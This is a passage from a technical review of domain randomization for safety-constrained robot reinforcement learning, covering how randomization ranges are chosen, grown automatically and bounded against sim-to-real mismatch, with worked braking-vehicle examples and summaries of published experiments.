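If every assumption holds and the robot's physics never changes, the fitted distribution does not need to cover rare values, because the budget only has to hold at ξ* and training concentrates there given enough data. But each assumption can fail in a way that makes the distribution miss the values where cost is highest.

Assuming one fixed ξ* can leave rare conditions out of training. Suppose a robot spends 98% of its time on floors with friction 0.7 and 2% on wet tile with friction 0.25. Even if the log recorded the friction exactly at each step, the best-fitting Gaussian would have a mean of 0.691 and a standard deviation of 0.063. Wet tile is seven standard deviations below the mean, so a value that low would come up about once in a trillion draws, and the policy would almost never train on wet tile even though the log contains it.

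The log also has to be informative. A vehicle that always brakes gently, at 1 m/s², moves identically on every floor with friction above about 0.1, so its log cannot be used to tell dry tile from wet. Careful driving produces the least information about the limit of grip, and better data would require skidding. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the fit approaches a set of equally good answers, but they cannot say how large this set is without further assumptions. For the gently braking vehicle, the fit could settle on a friction of 0.8 when the true value is 0.3.

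A small log raises another problem. The fitted width measures how much ξ appears to vary after accounting for known noise, not how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose each of ten observations equals the true parameter plus Gaussian noise of known standard deviation. About 65% of the time, the observations vary no more than the noise would explain, so the best-fitting distribution has zero width, even though the estimated mean still has a typical error of about a third of the noise's standard deviation.

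Finally, the simulator may be unable to reproduce the real system. The fit then converges to the parameter distributions that give the highest average log-probability to the kind of data in the log. If a walking robot rarely stumbles, ordinary steps will usually dominate that average, and the fit may be worst during the stumbles that lead to falls.

Logged data is a good guide to the centre of a parameter's range. The engineer needs other evidence to set the edges, such as measurements of the most slippery floor on the robot's route or the heaviest load its owner may put on it.

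### The price of width

The braking vehicle's worst-case speed is proportional to the square root of the lowest friction in the range. Widening the range from [0.4, 0.8] to [0.2, 0.8] cuts that speed by 29%, from 6.26 to 4.43 m/s. At 4.43 m/s on a floor with friction 0.6, the vehicle stops in 1.7 m of its available 5 m. If measurements put the friction between 0.55 and 0.65, it could drive at 7.35 m/s. The last column below shows what happens if spilled water then lowers the friction to 0.3.

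| Friction range | Speed, averaged budget | Speed, worst-case budget | Distance to stop from worst-case speed at friction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 7.41 m/s | 7.35 m/s | 9.2 m |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 6.57 m/s | 6.26 m/s | 6.7 m |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 5.05 m/s | 4.43 m/s | 3.3 m |

The relation between width and performance is less regular in trained robots. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a humanoid robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. Sideways speed and turning were about equally accurate with all three. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several simulated tasks. When the test conditions lay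 around the simulator's default physics, narrow randomization often performed better than no randomization, but widening the ranges further could undo part of the gain.

Czechmanowski and colleagues came closer to measuring safety violations. For each setting, they recorded how far and for how long the car strayed beyond the edge of the track over 20 laps. Wider randomization of friction made the car slower and kept it closer to the track, as the braking example predicts. But when they randomized all the vehicle's parameters, including mass and weight distribution, the car was slower and left the track more than with friction alone. They chose to vary only friction, with a standard deviation of 2%.

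They attribute this to the policy's lack of memory, which meant it had to drive in a way that was tolerable under every physics setting in the range, unlike the vehicle that taps its brakes to measure friction.

### Measuring more or randomizing more

Trials on a real robot are expensive, so an engineer must decide how many to use for measurement. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) varied the number of trials and the width of randomization independently. The "budget" in the title is a number of trials, not a limit on cost.

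Their "real" system was a simulated pendulum with a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. They ran 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 trials with random motor torques and noisy speed readings, and picked the mass and length that best predicted the readings. The policy then trained on values within 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the estimate. With ten random seeds per combination, this made 250 training runs. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

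| Training | Mean return |
|---|---|
| No trials, at any width | −717 to −771 |
| No trials, mass and length each from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 trials, no randomization | about −420 |
| 10 trials, no randomization | −344 |
| 50 trials, no randomization | −337 |

Ten trials closed nearly all of the gap. Once there was any data, randomization lowered the return, by 18 to 35 points at a width of 20% and by 165 to 198 points at 50%. The very wide range did no better than the wrong guess, even though it included the true values. More sensor noise raised the number of trials needed to about fifty. With no data, randomization helped significantly only when the true values were even further from the initial guess.

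Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that these conditions favour measurement. The simulator could match the target exactly, only two parameters were unknown, and the policies trained on wide ranges may have needed longer training. They expect wide ranges to be more useful when the simulator leaves out real physics.

The study also measures return, not cost, and its estimation error suggests that the answer could differ for a safety budget. After 50 trials, the average distance between the estimated and true parameter pair was still 0.64, down from 1.12. A 20% band around an estimate that far off cannot contain the true pair. The policy still performed well, so good control of this pendulum evidently did not require accurate values. But keeping the worst-case cost over such a band within budget would give no assurance that the real pendulum stays within it. The random torques used for measurement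 would also be risky on hardware.

### Parameters that vary together

Physical quantities often constrain each other. Static friction, which resists the start of sliding, is at least as large as dynamic friction, which acts during sliding. Jenelten and colleagues found that the standard sampler in Isaac Lab, a widely used robot training program, draws the two independently and then lowers the dynamic value if it exceeds the static one, so the two are exactly equal in too many draws.

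Both coefficients had a range of 0.5 to 1.2 in their work, so with independent uniform draws the dynamic value is the larger one half the time. Half of all simulated robots would then lose no grip when a wheel starts to slide, although that sudden loss is part of what makes a skid hard to control. Jenelten and colleagues instead drew the dynamic value first and then the static value from the interval between it and 1.2. They rejected drawing uniformly from all the permitted pairs, because that shifts dynamic friction toward low values. These are the resulting probabilities:

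| Sampling method | Exactly equal | Dynamic friction below 0.6 | Static exceeds dynamic by over 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, then lowered | 50% | 27% | 16% |
| Dynamic first, then static | 0% | 14% | 21% |
| Uniform over permitted pairs | 0% | 27% | 33% |

All three methods cover the same range, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether a policy meets a worst-case budget. It can affect whether the policy meets an averaged budget. If a policy has an expected cost of 100 when dynamic friction is below 0.6 and zero otherwise, its average cost is 26.5 under the first method and 14.3 under the second. With a budget of 25, correcting the sampler would make the policy comply without any change to the policy itself. If the cost came instead from a large difference between static and dynamic friction, the same correction would raise the average cost.

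Independent sampling can also make an accident look much rarer than it is. If an accident requires five parameters each to be in the worst fifth of its interval, independent sampling produces it once in 3,125 episodes. If each accident has a cost of 1,000, this adds only 0.3 to the average cost per episode. But cold weather can lower battery voltage, stiffen the joints and ice the ground on the same day. If all five parameters are in their worst fifth together on 5% of days, the true contribution is 50, twice the budget.

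Measurements also create correlations between parameters. Suppose a robot pushes a box with 20 N and the box accelerates at 1 m/s². A mass of 2 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.92 would explain this, and so would 4 kg with 0.41. Separate intervals for mass and friction would also allow 4 kg with 0.92, a box that 20 N could not move. A worst-case budget might then depend on a box that the measurement has already ruled out. Vuong and colleagues used a Gaussian without correlations and suggested richer distributions as future work. The Gaussian in offline domain randomization has a full covariance matrix, so it can represent this kind of correlation, but not a sharp boundary like the one between the two frictions.

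### Wide or narrow

Wide ranges are easiest to justify for quantities that are hard to measure or that change during operation. *Isaac Lab* (2025) recommends broad distributions for these, so that the policy becomes insensitive to them. However, Xie and colleagues found that unnecessary randomization could make policies conservative with little gain in robustness. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that implausible combinations of values can cause a policy to learn the wrong behavior, and advises engineers to measure first and randomize what remains uncertain.

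This advice works better for a link's mass, which an engineer can weigh once, than for floor friction, which can change between a measurement on Monday and use on Friday. To keep the robot within its safety budget, the interval should cover the values it may meet in use, even if a narrower interval earns more reward in tests. If the resulting policy is too slow, giving it memory or a friction sensor is safer than removing wet tile from the range. Some methods let the training process partly set the width, and it can widen the intervals as the policy improves. A wide interval may not be enough, though. When As and colleagues widened the throttle range for their simulated race car, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization still exceeded the safety budget.

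## Letting training set the range

An engineer can let the training program widen the randomization range as the policy improves, instead of fixing the range in advance. The best-known methods for this aim for high success rates over varied physics and have no separate safety cost. Whether such a method can help a policy stay within a safety budget depends on what the program tests before it widens the range.

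### Moving a boundary after each passed test

OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomization in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Each simulator parameter has its own interval, which starts as a single value based on measurements of the real hand. Training draws every parameter uniformly and independently from its current interval. In between, the program runs boundary tests:

1. Pick a parameter at random, and pick one end of its interval.
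2. Set the parameter to that end and draw all the others from their intervals.
3. Run the policy for an episode and record how many goals it reached.
4. Once there are m results for that end, compute their average p̄, move the end if necessary, and clear the results.

For the upper end b of an interval, the rule is

$$b \leftarrow \begin{cases} b+\Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_H,\\ b-\Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_L,\\ b & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

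where Δ is the step size and t_H and t_L are a high and a low threshold. The lower end follows the mirror image of this rule. An interval can therefore shrink as well as grow.

Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, used the method to train a robot arm that tilts a flat box against the wall of a bin and then grips it. The table's friction started at 0.3, and its range widened in steps of 0.1, twice at each end, to a final [0.1, 0.5]. The researchers fixed some boundaries by hand. For instance, the gripper's friction could fall from 3 to 2 but not rise.

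In ten trials on the real arm with each of ten objects and loads, the policy succeeded 78% of the time, against 33% for a policy trained without randomization. With a box covered in tape, which stuck to the wall, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, while the other policy succeeded in none. The experiment doesn't show whether growing the range works better than starting with a wide one, because the comparison policy had no randomization.

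*DeXtreme* (2022) adapted the method to parallel simulators. It ran boundary tests in 40% of the simulated environments, averaged up to 256 results at a time, and gave each parameter its own step size.

A boundary test puts only one parameter at its limit and draws the others independently, so it rarely checks a combination of extremes.

### Searching a fixed range for informative settings

Active domain randomization, also abbreviated ADR, is a different method. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, keep the range fixed and learn which values in it to draw more often.

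Their program runs the current policy in a reference simulator and in simulators with changed parameters. A classifier estimates which kind of simulator each recording came from. A second learner proposes the changed parameters, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. It therefore favours settings where the policy behaves recognizably differently from how it behaves in the reference simulator.

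One test task was landing a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20. Weak engines made landing harder, and policies trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than policies trained uniformly on all of it. The learned sampler chose strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps. It then concentrated on strong engines until the policy had mastered them, and after that on weak ones.

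However, a difference in behaviour does not measure danger. If a policy hits a wall equally often in both simulators, the recordings may look alike, and nothing then steers the sampler back to that setting.

### DORAEMON

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turned the growth of the range into an optimization problem. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for a policy π and the most spread-out training distribution μ on which that policy still succeeds often enough:

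$$\max_{\pi,\,\mu}\; \mathcal{H}(\mu) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[\text{success}\big] \ge g, \qquad \mathcal{H}(\mu) = -\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[\log \mu(\xi)\big].$$

The entropy 𝓗 measures how spread out a distribution is. For a uniform distribution on an interval, it is the natural logarithm of the width, so doubling the width adds about 0.69. The engineer chooses the minimum success probability g and writes a yes-or-no rule for what counts as success.

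In practice the program alternates between training the policy and updating μ. Each update maximizes entropy within a limit on how far the new distribution may move from the old one, measured by KL divergence. The program needs no extra episodes to predict the success rate under the new distribution. It reweights K finished episodes:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\mu_{\text{new}}(\xi_k)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(\xi_k)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{episode } k \text{ succeeded}].$$

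If the new distribution makes an icy floor twice as likely, each success on that floor counts double. The resulting estimate of success can be too optimistic. When the success rate falls below g, a back-up step moves μ toward the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. Training varied 17 parameters. One of the methods compared, LSDR, also adjusts the training distribution, but it optimizes average performance over a reference range that the engineer supplies.

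| Training method | Success in simulation, widest range | Success on the real arm, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Widest range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

All ten policies trained on the widest range from the start failed to learn anything useful, which is good evidence for growing the range gradually. Tiboni and colleagues attribute the weaker result of automatic domain randomization to wasted data, since each boundary test can change at most one end of one interval.

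They set g to 0.5 in all their experiments, so the program could keep widening the distribution even when half of the episodes failed. One advantage they mention is that catastrophic results under impossible dynamics don't affect the median return. This is a drawback for a safety budget, which is supposed to limit catastrophic results.

### Adjusting the distribution with real data

SimOpt (2019) and BayRn (2021), both older than DORAEMON, use the real robot to adjust μ. As He and Xu describe them, SimOpt changes the distribution until simulated runs match real trajectories, and BayRn searches for the distribution whose trained policy earns the most reward on the real system. Unlike SimOpt, BayRn needs reward measurements from the real robot, so the robot has to run policies trained on distributions that may turn out to be poor choices. Offline domain randomization uses only a log recorded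 before training.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) sets the range without running an unfinished policy on the real robot, which is what "safe" means here. The method trains several critics to agree on data from the range covered so far and to disagree on data from a slightly wider one. It then widens the range and trains again until the critics' disagreement about logged data from the real system falls below a threshold. The critics predict reward, so their agreement is no evidence that the cost is within budget.

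In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), the policy first trains on wide simulator parameter ranges, which leave it robust but inefficient. It then adapts to the real robot's dynamics with a safe reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

DORAEMON's distribution treats the parameters as independent. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a normalizing flow, a neural network that can represent far more complicated distributions. In six simulated tasks and one real one, the flow produced more robust policies than simpler learned distributions did. Because it is trained to maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, an engineer concerned with safety should check how often it draws dangerous, low-reward dynamics.

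*Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) decides whether to move each boundary of the range using the gradient of the critic's predicted reward with respect to that boundary. A boundary moves outward only if the move would lower the predicted reward, meaning that it would add harder environments. A critic trained on cost could be used in a similar way to extend the range toward dynamics with higher predicted cost.

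Self-paced methods shift the training distribution from easy cases toward a target the engineer specifies. According to *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calculating these shifts can take more computation than any other part of training.

*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for four-legged robots. The program accepts a wider range only if episodes last long enough, the robot follows its commands accurately enough, and the policy still performs well in the last range it passed. If any check fails, the program returns to the last successful policy and may later try a range between the one that passed and the one that failed. For example, if the policy passed with a 4 kg payload and failed with 10 kg, the next attempt might use 7 kg.

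Policies could sometimes handle a range later in training after failing on it earlier. Motor variation failed after about 4,500 rounds but later passed at a much wider setting. The hardest simulated test pushed seven groups of physical properties beyond realistic values at once. Policies trained by widening the four most useful groups succeeded in 36.8% of runs, compared with 28.1% for widening all seven and 14.7% for automatic domain randomization.

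Episode length partly reflects safety, because falls cut episodes short. But HORIZON has no cost budget, so a robot that walks for the whole episode while overloading its joints could pass.

Engineers can also ask a language model to propose the ranges. He and Xu describe one such system, DrEureka, whose ranges and rewards matched human-designed ones, but they consider its use for safety-critical choices an open question.

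### A test on reward can pass while the robot is unsafe

The braking vehicle, a hypothetical example, makes the problem easy to calculate. As before, it has 5 m to stop, and an overshoot counts as 1 against a budget of 0.1. The range starts at a friction of 0.6, and both ends move outward by 0.1 whenever the vehicle's speed in the boundary tests is at least 6 m/s. After each move, the policy retrains to meet the budget on average over the new range.

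| Friction range | Speed | Speed test | Expected cost at the lowest friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 7.67 m/s | pass | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 7.14 m/s | pass | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 6.57 m/s | pass | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.94 m/s | fail | 1 |

The second and third tests pass even though the vehicle overshoots every time on the most slippery floor, which is ten times the budget. The range stops growing only because the vehicle has become too slow.

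A test of success would help only if the definition of success included safety. In OpenAI's boundary tests, an episode ended if the hand dropped the cube or took too long to reach the next goal. Only the number of goals reached counted, so dropping the cube affected the range no differently from running out of time after the same number of goals. Zhou and Held defined success in simulation by the gripper's final position. In early trials with a stiffer controller, the real arm deformed the box and the surface of the bin, which a test of final position cannot detect. To protect against such damage, they used a more compliant controller.

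### A test on cost records what the policy can handle

Suppose the program instead moves the lower end of the friction range down if the expected cost there is at most 0.1, and up otherwise. Training now uses a worst-case budget, and the job requires a speed of at least 6 m/s. From that speed the vehicle can stop on floors with friction 0.5 and 0.4, so the lower end moves to 0.3. At 0.3 the vehicle overshoots and the expected cost exceeds 0.1, so the lower end moves back to 0.4.

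The range depends on the vehicle's braking and its timetable, not on the floors. If the building contains wet tile with a friction of 0.25, the range never reaches it. For a job that requires 7 m/s in the same building, the lower end would settle at 0.5. The policy stays within budget at every value in its settled range only because the program has removed the values where it would exceed the budget.

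If the policy were trained for an averaged budget, the range could hardly grow. On [0.5, 0.7], the policy would drive at 7.14 m/s and overshoot at 0.5, so the lower end would return to 0.6.

Chance can also move the boundary. If the true probability of an overshoot is 0.15, a test of 20 episodes will show an average cost of 0.1 or less about 40% of the time. With 256 episodes, this happens about 1% of the time. Rare accidents need even larger samples. The program also repeats the test many times, which makes an unsafe boundary more likely to pass at least once.

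### Published schemes that test cost

At least two published methods make training harder only when the cost is acceptable. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) trains an agent to reach a goal through increasingly difficult layouts of hazards, with a cost budget of 5. The agent moves to the next layout after a set number of training rounds in which it completed the task with an expected cost of at most β times the budget. A β below 1 requires extra caution on the easy layouts, while a β above 1 lets the agent reach the final layout sooner. Toonen and Simão report fewer violations during training, with little loss in performance.

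Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more flexible method, safe curriculum generation (SCG). It chooses a training distribution μ over task settings x, such as the position of a goal. The engineer specifies a target distribution μ*, and each update solves

$$\min_{\mu}\; W_2(\mu,\mu^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} J(\pi,x)\ge\zeta \text{ and } C(\pi,x)\le\tilde d & \text{for every } x \text{ that } \mu \text{ can draw},\\ W_2(\mu,\mu_+)\le\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

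The distance W₂ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The program moves as close to the target as it can while keeping reward high enough and cost low enough in every setting it uses. The last condition keeps μ near μ₊, a distribution built from settings where the policy has recently done well. Early in training, SCG first selects for settings with low cost, then for settings with high reward, and then approaches the target.

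The researchers compared SCG with eight other ways of choosing tasks, in a maze and in two simulated robot tasks, with a cost budget of zero. SCG reached zero median cost and the highest success rate in all three, with the fewest violations among the methods that did so. In the maze, a curriculum based on reward alone also ended with zero cost and 100% success, but it caused many more violations during training because it placed many early goals inside the hazard area. Koprulu and colleagues give no guarantee on the number of violations, and they note that SCG may need several rounds to find safe settings if it starts from unsafe ones.

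Neither method varied the physics. The policies in SCG also receive the task setting as an input, while the friction of a real robot's floor is seldom known. A literature search up to December 2026 found no published scheme that widens a range of friction, mass or other physical parameters only while expected cost stays within a budget. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning from camera images, likewise reports that little research combines curricula with safety.

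*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) takes a related approach, generating training scenarios in sequence to tighten statistical bounds on the probability of a violation. The bounds were better than those from other curricula on a simulated four-legged robot, but one competing method did about as well on a pole-balancing task.

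It is also uncertain how much gradually increasing the difficulty helps constrained training. In the HASARD tests, it nearly tripled the score on one task and raised the score on another by 33%. *CRAX* (2026) reports gains in two environments, where robots had to walk along a path or control their height, but none in a navigation task. The effect also depended on the algorithm.

### An averaged budget over a moving range

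If the training distribution changes during training, the meaning of "average cost within budget" changes too. In the braking example, a policy trained on friction in [0.5, 0.7] drives at 7.14 m/s and overshoots on 10% of the range. When the range widens to [0.4, 0.8], the same policy overshoots on 30% of it. If the range then narrows back to [0.5, 0.7], the average cost falls back to 0.1, although the vehicle drives as before.

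With a Lagrange multiplier, each widening can also make the expected cost exceed the budget for a while, because the multiplier takes time to rise. Koprulu and colleagues measure training violations with constraint violation regret, which adds up the amounts by which expected cost exceeds the budget under the distribution in use at the time. A curriculum can keep this total low by staying on easy tasks. The total matters most when training happens on real hardware, because violations in a simulator harm nobody.

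The more serious problem is uneven growth. An automatic scheme can keep raising the upper end of the friction range after the lower end has stopped moving. This adds easy floors, which raise the speed that an averaged budget permits. If the upper end grows from 0.8 to 1.2 while the lower end stays at 0.4, the permitted speed rises to 6.86 m/s. The average cost in the training log is still 0.1, but the cost on the original range of [0.4, 0.8] has doubled to 0.2.

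A fixed test range would reveal this. The engineer would set it before training, using evidence about the floors and loads the robot will meet, and regularly measure the policy's cost on it. If the training range never covers the test range, or if the policy exceeds the budget on part of the test range, the engineer learns which conditions still need a slower policy, a better sensor or a ban on operation.

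Tiboni and colleagues used a fixed range in this way to measure success. On two of their six simulated tasks, policies got worse on this range late in training, probably because they were exposed to very hard or impossible dynamics, so the researchers kept the best earlier policy. Koprulu and colleagues evaluated their final policies at individual goals across the fixed target area. The policies were safe and successful almost everywhere. The exceptions were some goals just above the hazards in one task, and an average over all goals could easily have hidden them.

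## When the real system lies outside the range

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes domain randomization as training on simulated environments varied enough to include the real one. A policy that meets a worst-case budget at every value in the range may still exceed it outside the range, or under physics that no value of ξ produces.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Training may have varied the right parameter over too narrow a range, so that the real value lies outside it. The hypothetical braking vehicle, trained for a worst-case budget on friction from 0.4 to 0.8, drives at 6.26 m/s and has 5 m to stop. At a friction of 0.3 it needs 6.7 m, so it overshoots every time, and its expected cost is 1 against a budget of 0.1. Even at 0.39 it needs 5.13 m. Training raised the speed until the vehicle could only just stop at a friction of 0.4, which left no margin for anything lower.

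A fixed-parameter mismatch arises when training keeps a parameter at one value and the real value is different. Suppose the simulated brakes respond at once but the real ones respond 0.1 s late. The vehicle travels another 0.63 m before it slows down, so it overshoots on floors with friction below 0.457, which make up 14% of the friction range it was trained on.

An unmodelled effect is real physics that no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces. Suppose a floor's friction falls with speed, from 0.45 near standstill to 0.26 at 6.26 m/s, while the simulator gives each floor a single friction value. An engineer who slowly drags a weight across the floor measures 0.45 and concludes that the floor is inside the range. From 6.26 m/s, the vehicle needs 6.3 m to stop, the same distance as on a simulated floor with friction 0.32. From 3 m/s, the matching value would be 0.39, so no single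 value reproduces the real floor.

The boundary between the last two kinds depends on the simulator. If the engineer adds a parameter for how quickly friction falls with speed, the unmodelled effect becomes an ordinary parameter that training can vary.

### A counterexample with identical simulators

The small counterexample by As and colleagues, in which two actions can lead to a costly but rewarding state, works for any mismatch ε between 0 and 0.25. The earlier figures used ε = 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the budget is 5.4 and the total cost of reaching the costly state is still 9.

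| Action | Chance of costly state, simulated | Chance of costly state, real | Expected cost, simulated | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More rewarding | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Less rewarding | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Training picks the more rewarding action, which uses the whole budget in simulation and exceeds it by 0.9 in reality. The less rewarding action would have been safe, but nothing in the simulated data favors it. Applying the budget to the worst-case simulator fails too, because all the simulators are identical.

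The real cost exceeds the budget by 9ε, so a mismatch of 0.001 leads to an excess of only 0.009. The counterexample proves that if a policy uses its full budget in simulation, even a very accurate simulator cannot guarantee that it will stay within budget on the real system, but it does not show that small mismatches cause large violations.

Widening the range would help here if the simulator had a parameter that shifted both probabilities by anything from −0.1 to +0.1. The more rewarding action would then have a cost of up to 6.3 in simulation, and a budget on the worst-case cost would rule it out. A budget on the average cost under a uniform distribution would still allow it, because the shifts cancel and the mean cost stays at 5.4.

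### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues also derive an upper bound on a policy's cost on the real system. Let p_ξ be the transition model at parameter value ξ, and let p\* be the real one. Let V\*(s) be the expected discounted cost on the real system when the robot follows policy π from state s onward.

Imagine a run that follows the simulator for its first k steps and the real physics from then on. With k = 0 its expected cost is the real cost C\*(π), and as k grows it approaches the simulated cost C(π, ξ). Going from k to k + 1 replaces one real transition with a simulated one, which changes the expected cost by γ^(k+1) times the average of

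$$g(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\xi}\big[V^*(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^*}\big[V^*(s')\big]$$

over the states and actions that the policy reaches at step k in the simulator. Adding up all these changes gives

$$C(\pi,\xi)-C^*(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\xi}\big[g(s,a)\big].$$

Here ρ_ξ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. The factor γ/(1 − γ) equals γ + γ² + γ³ + … and appears because the simulator can be wrong at every step. It is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

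The next step limits g using the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions:

$$W(p,q)=\inf_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\kappa}\big[\lVert x-y\rVert\big].$$

Each κ is a plan for turning distribution p into distribution q by moving probability from points x to points y. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance moved under any such plan. If two deterministic simulators predict positions 1 mm apart, their Wasserstein distance is 1 mm. Total variation, the measure in Fickinger and colleagues' lemma, would be at its maximum whether the positions were a millimetre or a kilometre apart.

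The derivation also needs a Lipschitz premise, which is that V\* changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The size of g is then at most L times the Wasserstein distance. Averaging over the training distribution gives the bound:

$$C^*(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\xi}\big[W(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

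In the counterexample, the bound equals the real cost. As and colleagues place the costly state at 1 on a line and the harmless one at 2. Turning the simulated outcome distribution of the first action into the real one means moving a probability of 0.1 a distance of 1, so W = 0.1. The first step has weight 1 − γ = 0.1 in ρ_ξ, and the later steps have no mismatch, so the average distance is 0.01. The cost from the costly state onward is 10 and from the harmless one 0, so L = 10. The extra term is therefore 9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, and adding it to 5.4 gives the real cost of 6.3.

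If the engineer knew only that W was at most 0.1 everywhere, the extra term would be 9 × 10 × 0.1 = 9, and the bound would be 14.4. The largest possible cost in the example is 9, so this bound would be useless. The simulator's error matters only in the states that the policy visits.

### Why the bound is hard to use

The Lipschitz premise can fail near a sharp limit. The braking vehicle's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when its stopping point passes 5 m, so no finite L works. Random variation in the stopping point smooths the jump. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the probability of an overshoot rises by at most about 4 per metre. But with γ = 0.99, an average position error of 1 mm per step could still add about 0.4 (99 × 4 × 0.001) to the bound, four times the budget.

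L can also contain a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), because V\* is itself a sum of future costs, as in the counterexample. As and colleagues also measure distance by the sum of the coordinate differences in their premise, but by straight-line distance in their Wasserstein distance. Making the two consistent can multiply the extra term by up to the square root of the number of coordinates, which is six for a robot with 36 coordinates.

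The main practical obstacle is that nobody knows p\*, so an engineer cannot calculate the distance from simulation alone. SPiDR estimates the distance from how much the simulators' predictions differ, and turns the estimate into a disagreement penalty.

The bound nevertheless helps to explain what a wider range can do. The same inequality holds for each ξ separately, before any averaging. A policy that meets a worst-case budget therefore satisfies

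$$C^*(\pi)\;\le\; d+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\inf_{\xi\in\Xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\xi}\big[W(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\big],$$

where only the closest simulator matters. Adding more simulators can lower the smallest distance but never raise it, and if one of them matches reality exactly, the extra term is zero. Under an averaged budget the extra term depends on the average distance, which can grow when the range widens to include simulators that are nothing like the real system.

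### Experiments with out-of-range values

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, by Gengyue Han and Yiheng Feng, tests policies at increasing distances from the training range. Its method trains an encoder, a network that turns the robot's recent movements into a short list of numbers describing the physics. The policy takes these numbers as input and becomes less cautious as the robot gathers data.

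In the navigation task, a simulated robot has to reach goals among hazards. The tests varied the same five parameters as training, at three levels that Han and Feng call mild, medium and high. For example, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times its default in training, from 0.8 to 2.0 at the mild level and from 0.4 to 2.0 at the high level. Safety costs generally rose with the level, but the new method stayed within the limit at all three.

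If the draws are uniform and independent, all five parameters fall inside their training intervals in about 47% of mild tests, 43% of medium tests and 0.5% of high tests. The mild and medium levels are therefore about equally far from training, and only the high level nearly always tests the policy outside its training range.

The driving task is more severe. A car has to keep a safe distance in a line of traffic, and its brake strength was 0.5 to 1.0 times the default in training but 0.2 to 0.5 times in the tests. With the default mass and brake force, the weakest brakes in training could slow the car at 9 m/s², while the weakest in the tests could manage only 3.6 m/s². These are the average costs in the tests:

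| Method | Navigation, budget 10 | Driving, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| Adversarial training | 24.1 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 18.5 |
| Latent embedding | 8.9 | 16.8 |

Every method had met the navigation budget in training. Ordinary domain randomization did worse than no randomization in navigation but better in driving, so it did not protect reliably beyond its range. In navigation, the new method's safety meant a lower reward, 50 compared with 83 for domain randomization.

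Most of the improvement came from inferring the physics. In navigation, the encoder alone brought the cost down to 10.1, and adjusting the level of caution lowered it to 8.9. Han and Feng prove their safety guarantee only for a real system inside the training distribution, so it does not cover the out-of-range tests. Those tests also used the same simulator with different settings, so they provide no evidence about effects the simulator doesn't model.

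### Experiments with parameters that training kept fixed

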